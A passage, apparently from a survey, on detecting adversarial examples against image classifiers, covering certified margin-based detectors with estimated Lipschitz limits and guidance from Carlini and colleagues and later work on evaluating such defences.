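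*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a score with a useful guarantee. The score is the margin, the highest output's lead over the second highest. Suppose that moving an image by a distance of 1 can change any class's lead by at most 2. A wrong class starts behind, so an adversary who moves the image by 0.5 can give it a lead of at most 1. Rejecting every input with a margin of 1 or less therefore catches every successful adversarial example of that size, however the adversary made it.

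When the outputs are logits, the margin is a log-odds, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that interpretation. Doubling all the logits would change the class probabilities but not the detector's decisions, because the margin and the limit on how fast it can change would both double. The detector needs a limit that holds at every point an adversary can reach.

Such limits are known for specially designed networks, but for ordinary ones they are too loose to be useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the limit around each input, and the guarantee fails without warning if the estimate is too low. With a standard VGG16 on CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every tested adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size, but the formal guarantee covered only 62 to 82 percent of them. At a Euclidean perturbation limit of 0.5, one version also rejected 93.6 percent of clean images.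 Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2 percent, which is far too high for most uses. With a vision transformer on ImageNet and a much smaller perturbation limit of 0.1, the false-positive rate was 3.6 percent.

### How to test a detector

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise researchers to assume that the adversary knows how the whole defence works. They allow small secrets, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but not a secret algorithm. Success against an adversary who doesn't know about the defence is, in their words, an "absolute bare-minimum". For systems that reject inputs, they also ask researchers to report accuracy on clean data and an ROC curve.

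One of their sanity checks, which is easy to apply to published tables, is that a larger $\epsilon$ should never make the best attack less successful. GBZ with logit detection fails this check on MNIST. The share of undetected errors under PGD peaked at an intermediate $\epsilon$, so the attacks at larger values were far from the worst case.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image, because each attack's average can understate how often the system fails. If one attack succeeds on 20 percent of images and another succeeds on a different 20 percent, the system fails on 40 percent.

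Later advice is similar. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the altered inputs stay within the stated limit, and reporting how often the attacks succeed, so that readers can tell whether the detector is good or the attack was weak. Tramèr asks for the error rate of the whole system, counting rejected clean inputs as errors. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) reports an upper limit on this error rate for a detector built on a class-conditional variational autoencoder, but the adversary in that test had only partial knowledge, so the result isn't a worst case.

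*Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial machine learning, argues that progress has been slow even on small changes to images, and that poor evaluations have often held it back. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems and mentions adversarial examples, but doesn't specify how to test for them. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues offers a common vocabulary for future standards and practice guides.
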